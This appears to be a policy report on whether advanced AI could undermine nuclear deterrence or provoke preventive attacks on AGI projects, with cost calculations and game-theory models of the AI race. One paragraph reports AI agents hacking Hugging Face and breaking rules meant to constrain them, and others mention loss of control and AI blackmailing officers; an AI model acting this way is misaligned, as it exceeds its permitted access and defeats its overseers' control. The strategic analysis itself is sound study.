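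An attacker knows where silos are, so their safety depends on blast protection and on launching before the warheads arrive. Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low, flat path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. He also cites work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on missile accuracy. If missiles missed by only a few metres on average, an attacker could use small warheads that cause little or no fallout, and Pimpale estimates that such an attack would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. The lower death toll might weaken the moral objection to attacking, but greater accuracy would not help an attacker find hidden weapons.

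### Command and control

A state that cannot find all of its rival's weapons might try to stop the order to fire them. Fearon's main answer is to separate command systems from other networks, which governments already do to a significant degree and could do more thoroughly. Submarines and mobile launchers have to receive their orders by signal, and he suggests protecting these links with strong encryption and random code tables on paper. Even a successful intrusion would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it immediately with missiles or overthrow the rival's government.

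Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons are fairly primitive technology and that operators do not connect them to networks, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be more exposed. An intruder's hidden code would also have to go unnoticed until the attack and then work everywhere, and the intruder could hardly test it without revealing it.

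In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reports on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. The incident is weak evidence about nuclear launch networks, because Hugging Face serves its customers over the internet. A direct test would need back-up channels, staff who look for faults, and a network with no outside connection. It would also have to measure how long the failure lasted.

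Even Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, though he expects AI that finds software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos model has done, to delay warnings or make commanders doubt them. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) argues that modernising American nuclear command depends on governance and resilience as well as technical upgrades. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail officers in the chain of command, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's five most urgent problems.

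Some countermeasures would create new dangers. A state that feared assassination by AI-guided drones might let more people order a nuclear launch, which in the United States, as far as is publicly known, only the president can do. Goldstein and Salib also expect more states to consider a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless officials regularly send a coded stop signal. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses a proposal by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin for an American automated response based on AI. It also describes the false alarm of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be wrong. A machine that retaliated on warning alone might have started a war.

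### Missile defence

An attacker with a near-perfect missile shield would not need to destroy all of its rival's weapons in a first strike, because the shield could intercept nearly all of the rest. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, similar to an American plan of the 1980s called Brilliant Pebbles, and notes that the United States is already pursuing a defence called Golden Dome. He assesses such a shield by its cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the side building missiles wins. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the side building the shield would win.

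Pimpale forecasts a smaller saving than this example needs. A tenfold reduction would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and only a hundredfold reduction would bring it to $100,000. His evidence comes partly from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and AI might do most of that work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on production, including technicians' labour and materials. If automation could not reduce half of that and everything else became free, costs would fall by a factor of about four to six. Pimpale argues that components would get cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand.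 His forecast also leaves out robots, which might cut costs further.

A rival can respond by avoiding the shield. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, cheap decoys, and underwater weapons such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia developed partly out of concern about American missile defence. A state might also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia for its attack on the airfields, and drug traffickers get past border controls every day. To be safe, the attacker would need to defend its ports and borders as completely as its skies. Goldstein and Salib describe a threat that needs no delivery, in which a weaker state detonates a hidden stockpile, perhaps large enough to cause a nuclear winter. This threat would be believable only from a government that already expected to be destroyed.

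These responses make a perfect shield very unlikely, but even a leaky one can weaken stability, as Kent and Thaler found.

### New weapons and economic growth

Goldstein and Salib mention directed-energy weapons, genetically targeted pathogens and millions of autonomous combat drones. Most such weapons would add ways to hurt a rival without removing its ability to retaliate. A pathogen might kill much of a country's population, but the country's submarine crews could still launch their missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see more danger in autonomous weapons, which might destroy command centres and nuclear forces especially quickly. States could also use them to cause havoc without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim threatened force to make them stop.

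Fearon compares open-ended speculation about AGI to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they play. He therefore looks for limits on what AGI could do. It cannot break the laws of physics. It cannot determine which route of attack a general has chosen by a private coin toss, at least until the order goes out. It also cannot reliably predict a single event that depends on countless hidden interactions, such as whether two countries will be at war in a given year.

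Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to call a strategic monopoly impossible, but it doesn't show how likely one is. A rival with slightly weaker AI might also find defences that nobody has thought of.

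Some advocates expect AGI to make its owner so rich that rivals have to give way. Fearon thinks wealth gives a state little power to seize territory from a nuclear-armed rival. Wealth would matter more where the nuclear threat is not believable. Goldstein and Salib argue that if the United States lost the AGI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A state with AGI might therefore win many proxy wars without attacking a rival's nuclear forces. Growth could also pay for the satellites and interceptors in Pimpale's plan, which is the most plausible way for growth to threaten those forces.

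### Would a lead last?

The attacker needs time to build these systems, and its lead has to last that long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest numbering levels of AI capability. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but a state at level 30 facing one at level 29 might gain very little. They leave open how large a lead would be enough, and give several reasons why a large one would be hard to keep:

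- Extra computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller gains, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of the leading one, a technique called distillation.
- Spies can steal a model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the fifth level can stop the most determined operations by well-resourced states, most experts place AI companies at level 2 or 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think companies are very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months.
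- A rival that expects to be dominated may sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

The main reason to think AGI could give one state such an advantage is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI doing AI research. If each system quickly built a better one, a small lead could become a large one before rivals caught up through spying or imitation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage. That risk reduces the expected gain from racing, but it would not reassure a rival that fears the leader will keep control.

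A state that steals an AI model could still lag behind, because it gains no extra chips or factories and needs the skill to run and improve the model. But a follower only needs enough of its nuclear weapons to survive a first strike. A lead of a few months in AI models would be too short to launch large satellite constellations, build tens of thousands of interceptors and put a drone behind every submarine, and a rival would see much of the construction. Pimpale forecasts that the cost savings could come by the mid-2030s, and the first satellite of the American radar constellation is due in 2028.

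Defenders also take years to build or modify nuclear weapons systems. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI sped up the attacker's work but not the defender's, countermeasures could arrive too late. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online forum post, illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case set in the 1950s. If the United States had acquired a finished intercontinental missile while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, the Americans would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets diversified their forces, and the Soviets would have been tempted to attack first. In reality, new weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to adapt. Governments can still deploy decoys, disperse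 launchers and raise alert levels much faster than they can build submarines.

### When leaders are wrong about the advantage

Leaders act on their estimate of the advantage, which may be wrong. Suppose state A would strike if it thought an attack by state B more than 30 per cent likely, and it now puts the chance at 10 per cent. Its intelligence service then mistakenly reports that B's AI has found A's submarines. If A's estimate rises to 40 per cent, it strikes, just as it would if the report were true. B may also overestimate its own advantage. If it wrongly believes it has found every submarine, it may attack and suffer retaliation.

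In 1983 the Soviet Union was using a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, and it raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise. *Out of the Loop Again* attributes the scare partly to bias in the Soviet assessment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to leave less time for military decisions, and so less time to correct errors like this. Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to launch even if no such strike were possible. Pimpale, who thinks one may become possible, expects rivals to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching on warning before anyone has built the systems they fear.

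In *Averting Attacks Against AGI Development*, a chapter in the RAND volume, Karl Mueller argues that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then fails. He thinks both conditions depend more on what leaders expect AGI to do than on what it can do. He is fairly optimistic that deterrence would hold, because leaders tend to avoid large risks that they recognise. By AGI he means AI that does a broad range of complex tasks better than humans and can improve itself, and he doesn't expect it before the 2030s.

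Mueller sorts the ways to discourage an attack on AGI development into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. Protection makes an attack look less likely to succeed, but it can be expensive and can slow research. Threats may cost less but work poorly against sabotage that the attacker expects to hide. Reassurance, such as sharing technology or being open about research, makes peace more attractive but may also teach a rival how to attack. A government can combine these approaches, but it cannot protect its AI projects as well as possible while also leaving them vulnerable to reassure its rival.

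He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power of AGI when its rival feels insecure. The American government would find this hard to ensure, because AI companies seeking investment have strong reasons to make large claims.

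## Why might a state attack a rival's AGI project before it succeeds?

A government might attack a rival's unfinished AGI project because it fears that the rival will be far stronger in a few years and that nobody will then be able to restrain it. Such an attack would be preventive, so the nuclear threshold F/S does not apply to it. An attack would be preemptive only at a late stage, if the rival had a working system and seemed about to use it, for example to disable the networks that carry the government's launch orders.

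### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should prefer to agree beforehand on roughly the division a war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave two main reasons they may fail to agree. Each side has private information about its own strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, and neither can bind itself to keep the bargain later. Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies both reasons to superintelligence and thinks the second matters more.

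He imagines a state called Strongland with an 80 per cent chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. To put numbers on the example, suppose the two dispute something worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 10. Strongland can expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from fighting, and Weakville 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Any peaceful split that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than war.

Now suppose Weakville is building a weapon that will reverse the odds next year. Weakville could then expect 70 from a war and would accept no less, leaving Strongland at most 30. Weakville would gladly promise today to leave Strongland 75 next year, because a war now would leave Weakville with only 10. But once it has the weapon, it will have no reason to keep the promise, and Strongland knows this. Strongland therefore does better to fight now for 70 than to wait for at most 30, although both states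 would prefer the promised split. This happens only if the shift is large. If Strongland's chance of winning fell only to 75 per cent, next year's split would give it between 65 and 85, and the middle of that range, 75, is better than the 70 it expects from fighting now.

A state that has fallen behind in an AGI race is, like Strongland, secure now but expects to be weak later. Delaney points out that other countries usually provide what enforcement treaties have, by cutting trade and military cooperation with a state that breaks them. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, other countries could no longer enforce treaties this way, and the owner could ignore every agreement it had already made. He puts the chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone will gain such an advantage at more than 50 per cent. He adds that if the rival could guarantee that it would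 share the wealth and leave other countries alone, accepting its superintelligence would be far more attractive than risking a nuclear war.

As possible remedies, Delaney suggests lie detectors good enough to show whether leaders intend to honour a treaty, or a superintelligence designed to refuse to help its own government subjugate other countries. Either would have to work before one state gained the advantage, and its rival would need some way to check that the remedy worked.

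Private information makes a bargain harder to reach. Satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it, and Delaney expects this problem to grow as companies keep their best models for internal use. He thinks more openness would probably reduce the danger, though a government that learned more about a rival's progress might also become more alarmed. Rendall and colleagues see the same difficulty in judging the balance of power generally, since AI can't be counted the way missiles can, and two states might go to war, each believing it was likely to win.

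### A threshold for preventive attack

A simple calculation, similar to the nuclear one, shows how sure a government would have to be of its rival's success before attacking. Let C be the attacker's cost, including any retaliation, and L its loss if the rival gains a decisive advantage. Let q be the attacker's estimate of the chance that the rival will gain that advantage if left alone, and s the fraction of that chance that the attack would remove.

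If the state waits, it expects to lose q × L. If it attacks, it pays C and still faces the danger that the attack did not remove, which is (1 − s) × q × L. Attacking looks better when C + (1 − s)qL is less than qL, which is the same as

q > C/(sL).

The table gives the threshold for L = 100.

| Share of the danger removed (s) | C = 10 | C = 30 | C = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
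| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | out of reach |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | out of reach | out of reach |

An attack can be worthwhile only if s, the share of the danger it removes, is greater than C/L. If s is less than C/L, the threshold is above 1 and therefore out of reach. For example, if C is 30 and the attack removes only a quarter of the danger, attacking is a mistake even for a government that is certain its rival will succeed.

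Few attacks would end a programme for good. If a strike destroyed some data centres and the rival needed 18 months to replace them, s would depend on what the attacker did in that time. A state close behind might catch up, but one far behind might only delay the rival's success, in which case s would be near zero.

The cost C depends mainly on the risk of a wider war. A strike with a direct cost of 10 and a 20 per cent risk of a war costing 100 has C = 30. If the risk rises to 50 per cent, C rises to 60.

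The commitment problem affects L. If the attacker thought a dominant rival had a one in four chance of mistreating it, L would fall from 100 to 25. With C = 30, even a perfect attack would then not be worth making. If the rival could make a believable promise of restraint, it could therefore prevent an attack without slowing its project.

The threshold for attack can be crossed even if neither side fears being struck. In a nuclear crisis, a government that can see its rival is peaceful has no reason to strike first, but a preventive attacker may believe its rival is peaceful today and attack anyway because it fears the rival's later intentions. Protected forces therefore do less to remove the temptation to attack than they do in a nuclear crisis. A rival's secure second strike still raises C, and the attacker's own lowers q if the attacker trusts it to survive whatever AGI can do.

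The numbers are also less reliable than Kent's, because q and s are guesses about technology. To estimate q, a government has to judge whether AGI is feasible soon, whether the rival will reach it first, and whether AGI would give the rival a decisive advantage. To estimate s, it has to know where the rival keeps its models and chips and how quickly the rival could replace them.

### Who would be tempted to attack?

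Burdette and Demelash (2025) study the same decision without equations in their RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which has a later version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. They ask what would follow politically if rapid progress towards AGI continued, without trying to judge how likely AGI is.

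They expect preventive attack to be most likely when a state foresees a large shift in power that will leave it exposed to a hostile rival, and when force seems a worthwhile way to avoid that decline. The newsletter Import AI quotes their framework's four variables, which match the terms of the threshold quite closely.

- **The expected shift in power.** A large shift raises L. A shift that is likely to happen raises q.
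- **How well different preventive strategies would work.** This is s, and it differs between, say, sabotage and bombing.
- **What those strategies would cost.** This is C.
- **Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.** Leaders who expect a war sooner or later give up less by fighting now, which lowers C. They also have more to fear from a stronger rival, which raises L.

According to the report, an attack is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. It is even more likely if they also believe that these changes will come quickly and that the first state to build AGI will keep its lead.

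Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which such pressure might lead to war. They judged that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that an attack by a state with AGI to preserve its monopoly was relatively more likely than an attack to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The threshold suggests why. Before anyone has AGI, an attacker has to guess what it can do, whereas a state that already has it can estimate q and L largely from experience. Its AGI may also improve its sabotage and its defences against retaliation, raising s and lowering C. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has none of these advantages and would be attacking a country that is ahead of it.

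The leader, however, has less to lose if its rival succeeds. A leader that loses its monopoly becomes its rival's equal, whereas a follower that fails to prevent one may end up at its rival's mercy. Suppose the loss, L, is 40 for the leader and 100 for the follower. If the leader's attack costs 10 and removes 80 per cent of the danger, its threshold is about 0.31. If the follower's attack costs 30 and removes half of the danger, its threshold is 0.60, so the leader is easier to tempt. But if the follower can still retaliate with nuclear weapons and the leader's cost is also 30, the leader's threshold rises to about 0.94. The ranking therefore depends heavily on AGI making retaliation less frightening, which Fearon and Pimpale dispute. The ranking is also a judgement drawn from scenarios, and there is no past AGI race to check it against.

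In issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2025) described a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they tell leaders how powerful AI may become, they may raise the risk of an attack, but if they keep quiet, those leaders will be unprepared. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which builds such systems.

### Does racing invite an attack?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider the problem from the side of the state that might be attacked. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Advocates of a race to AGI generally assume that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument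 and conclude that a race would then be extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would rationally see an American project as a threat to their existence. They could not deter the United States once the project had succeeded, so they would have to act before then. Katzke and Futerman call this a preemptive attack, but in the terms used here it is preventive. A full nuclear strike would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. A limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or perhaps tactical nuclear weapons might look containable, and Katzke and Futerman think having non-nuclear options makes an attack more likely.

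However, a cheaper attack has a lower threshold only if it still removes enough of the danger. With L = 100, a cyberattack that costs 5 and removes a tenth of the danger has a threshold of 0.50, the same as a missile strike that costs 30 and removes six-tenths. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the attacker believing it could destroy enough infrastructure to erase the American lead, and they do not estimate how likely that is.

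They see only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing, and the United States has no need to race either. The project might stay secret, but rivals could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. Or China might think its chance of winning was good enough to keep racing rather than attack.

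The last possibility requires a very close race, which undermines a popular argument for trying to win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy American lead would give the US time to slow down and work on safety during an intelligence explosion. But a lead that long is also large enough to frighten China into attacking, and a race close enough to reassure China leaves neither side time to slow down for safety work.

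Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American models, it can keep pace and the United States gains little from racing, but if tight security prevents theft, China has more reason to use force. Tight security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack and so raise s.

A numerical example in the paper shows how a government might convince itself to race anyway. The United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so a government concerned only with its own survival would build. The example leaves out the danger, described in the rest of the paper, that building could provoke a war. If the chance of an equally disastrous war is 15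 per cent, the total risk of building is about 23.5 per cent (1 − 0.85 × 0.90), slightly higher than the 20 per cent risk of holding back.

Katzke and Futerman model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks the other is more than about 89 per cent (8/9) likely to race. This threshold depends on how much better mutual restraint is than winning. A state that values winning at 9 instead of 2 should race if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to race.

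The argument is aimed at people who accept the two assumptions, and it works well against them. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage has less reason to fear an attack, but also less reason to race.

### Reasons to expect restraint

Rendall and colleagues count war as one of three dangers of a race, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI, but they give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which keeps q low. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a programme, which keeps s low. The leading programmes belong to two nuclear powers, which keeps C high, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless.

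They do not think this settles the matter, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. Officials who had put q at 5 per cent might then raise it to 70 per cent within weeks, with little time to check. Their earlier doubt would have prevented an attack only while there was little reason for one.

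Readers who replied to Delaney's essay thought he had overestimated the danger. One of them, who had looked into the question for some time, put the chance that a lone superintelligence brings a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, because it is very hard to eliminate a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. If a government also thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to develop superintelligence alone, q is below 0.06 on the reader's estimate and at least 0.30 on Delaney's. With L = 100 and C = 30, the threshold for a perfect attack is 0.30, so the disagreement determines whether the attack is worthwhile. For an attack that removes half of the danger, the threshold is 0.60, which is twice Delaney's minimum.

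Another reader expected even advanced AI to look mostly like a benign commercial product whose military uses grew slowly and out of sight, more like the spread of computers than the arrival of nuclear weapons. This is plausible if AI advances gradually but less so if it advances suddenly, and Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage requires a sudden advance.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* disputes the claim that governments lack the foresight to act. It argues that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI development, that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres, and that Chinese analysts will probably be as alert to AI's importance as American ones. These points make it likely that states will have sabotage plans ready, but they are weaker evidence that a leader would order an attack that might start a war.

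Leaders would have to believe several things at once before attacking a rival's AGI project. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the premises behind a Chinese attack. The first is that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The paper treats each country as a single decision-maker, but acknowledges that this describes China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. China might therefore have to interpret what several companies were doing, and might mistake a commercial launch for a national bid for dominance.

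The RAND paper *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that when leaders cannot tell how large or near the danger is, their uncertainty might either strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage them from taking great risks. If intelligence officers estimate that q lies between 0.1 and 0.7, a leader who plans for the worst will put it above a threshold of 0.30, and a leader who demands proof will not.

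A government may also be wrong that its rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that much of the lobbying that portrays a race comes from the American technology industry. Washington has not consistently acted as though it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could cause one by persuading China that it has to compete.

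War could also start without a decision to attack anyone's data centres. China claims Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war.

### Pressure on the project under threat

A state still building AGI has no AGI to use before an attack, so use-or-lose pressure takes a different form. If the state believes that the finished system will protect it, fear of attack gives it a reason to finish sooner and deploy with less testing.

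Suppose a developer counts losing control of its AGI as a loss of 100 and an attack on its project as a loss of 50. If it deploys now, it has a 20 per cent chance of losing control, so its expected loss is 20. Six months of testing would cut that chance to 10 per cent. If the risk of attack is 2 per cent a month, the chance of an attack during the tests is about 11 per cent and the expected loss from testing first is about 15, so the developer does better to test. If the risk of attack is 6 per cent a month, the chance of an attack during the tests is about 31 per cent and the expected loss rises to about 22, so the developer does better to deploy untested.

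Rendall and colleagues expect fear of a rival's lead to make even responsible developers cut corners, and Katzke and Futerman expect a race to draw resources away from research on controlling AI. Fear of attack would add to both effects, because proceeding more cautiously would leave a project exposed to attack for longer.

The potential attacker may notice signs of hurry, such as new construction or shorter testing, and conclude that q has risen and that little time is left. This makes an early attack more attractive, which gives the developer more reason to hurry. As with Schelling's warning systems, the fears stabilize only if neither side reacts too strongly.

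A system deployed early may not give the developer a decisive advantage, or even deter an attack. The developer would then have accepted a greater risk of losing control and still be exposed to its rival.

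## What do game-theory models of the AGI race predict?

A state may rush its AGI project because it fears an attack or because it expects its rival to rush. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 model the second reason as a game between two states, usually the United States and China. Most of them leave out attack, so each state decides only how carefully to develop AI or when to deploy it. Their predictions range from a race that does not slow however great the danger to a moratorium that each state would choose out of self-interest. The same letter may mean different things in different models.

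### A race with a shared cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop it. Each country chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that develops AGI receives A. The other receives B, which is above zero because it can still adopt the technology. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

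If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x. Accelerating therefore raises a country's expected prize by

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Suppose that A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, so G is 16. The table shows what one country can expect from each choice.

| Country's choice | c = 10, rival at baseline | c = 10, rival accelerates | c = 30, rival at baseline | c = 30, rival accelerates |
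|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 34 | 60 | 14 |
| Accelerate | 66 | 50 | 46 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both accelerate and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. When c is 30, neither country gains by accelerating if its rival holds back, or by holding back if its rival accelerates, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when c passes G.

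Even then, with these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than G/c. This threshold is about 53 per cent when c is 30 and 10 per cent when c is 160.

In the model, a country certain that its rival is accelerating will accelerate too, however large c is. This is because the model assumes that one accelerated programme imposes the whole cost, even if the cautious country reaches AGI first, and that a second adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerated programmes were more dangerous than one. Suppose c is 30 if one country accelerates and 50 if both do. If its rival accelerates, a country then gets 10 from accelerating and 14 from holding back, so both countries hold back whatever they expect the other to do.

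### What repetition adds

Countries can revise their plans as research advances, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race played in rounds. In each round, AGI arrives with a fixed probability *a*, which ends the game. Otherwise, both countries collect a return from ordinary AI progress and play again. A country's return is R when both are cautious, T when it accelerates alone, and M when both accelerate.

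If each country has to choose one pace for the whole race, mutual caution is stable when

a(G − c) < (1 − a)(R − T).

Abraham and colleagues conclude that caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely in any given round, because the returns before AGI then matter more. This holds if caution brings higher returns than racing during that period. If a company that moves faster also sells more, the payoff for racing against a cautious rival (T) is greater than the payoff for mutual caution (R), and a long wait for AGI favours racing.

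Cooperation is easier if countries can react to each other. Suppose both start at the baseline pace and both accelerate permanently if either one cheats. Mutual caution then holds when

c + (R − M)(1 − a)/a > aG + (1 − a)(T − M).

This example uses G = 16 and c = 10, which gave a prisoner's dilemma in the single game, with R = 2, M = 1 and T = 4. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 19 and the right side is 4.3, so neither country cheats. Cheating improves a country's odds for only one round, when AGI probably won't arrive, and the race that follows imposes the shared cost on both countries. If the chance is 80 per cent, the left side is 10.25 and the right side is 13.4, so both countries accelerate. With these numbers, cooperation fails once the chance of AGI in a round passes about 60 per cent.

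The model keeps that chance constant. In reality it would presumably rise as research advanced, and countries that foresaw a final sprint would have less to lose by cheating before it. Countries would also need to detect cheating before they could punish it, which is why Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification.

### Sabotage as the stable outcome

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as able to damage each other's programmes. It begins with a single prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each country does better by sabotaging the other.

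As an invented example, suppose two countries each get 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 6 and its victim gets 1. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. This result depends on a lone saboteur getting more than it would if both cooperated. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes relying on restraint, assurance and resilience. In this example, resilience would remove the incentive to sabotage a cooperating rival if it cut the saboteur's payoff from 6 to below 5.

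Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. (In this report's terms, a strike to stop a rival from acquiring such weapons would be preventive.) He finds that each addition makes competition fiercer and the balance less stable.

His finding on repetition seems to contradict that of Abraham and colleagues, but repetition can either sustain or undermine cooperation. If both sides know which round is the last, they cheat in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. That leaves them nothing to protect in the round before, so they cheat then too, and so on back to the first round. A weapon that let its owner cheat without fear of retaliation could have the same effect.

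Root finds room for cooperation only when he includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous systems. These could lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. In the invented example, suppose each country loses a further 3 unless both cooperate. Cooperation is then stable, because a country that sabotages alone gets 3, while it would get 5 by cooperating. Mutual sabotage is also stable, because a country that stops alone gets −2, while it would get −1 by continuing, so the shared danger does not end sabotage that is already under way.

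### Deploying at an expected loss

David Tan, a finance scholar, believes that a shared danger would not slow the race at all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), he studies the last stage, when two states can each deploy AGI and must decide whether to go first. By "preemption" he means deploying first, not a military strike. His AGI far exceeds human ability in every economically relevant field, so it is what this report calls superintelligence.

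Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it and p the chance that it proves safe. If it does not, each state suffers a loss D. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the follower receives a share S of the value. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

The term (1 − p)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)p). Tan expects S to be close to zero because he assumes the winner would dominate the loser completely.

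He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. There p is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used (Tan writes it as the Greek letter pi), and V is the value of winning. A state that waits gets 0, because the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. A first strike is worthwhile only if V exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

With I = 1 and D = 100, the threshold is about 12 if the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success and 910 if it has a 10 per cent chance. Doubling D to 200 raises the threshold at 10 per cent to 1,810. For AGI, with the same numbers and S = 0, the threshold is about 1.1 at a 90 per cent chance of success and 10 at a 10 per cent chance, regardless of D.

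When p is 0.1, deploying AGI has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 910, but a state will deploy to avoid coming second if V is above 10. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". If V is 100, the state that deploys can expect to lose 81 and the one that follows 90, so both would be better off if neither deployed. The region grows with D, because a greater possible disaster raises the upper limit but not the lower one. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes a similar argument for a policy audience and calls mutually assured destruction "merely a baseline condition" of the AGI race.

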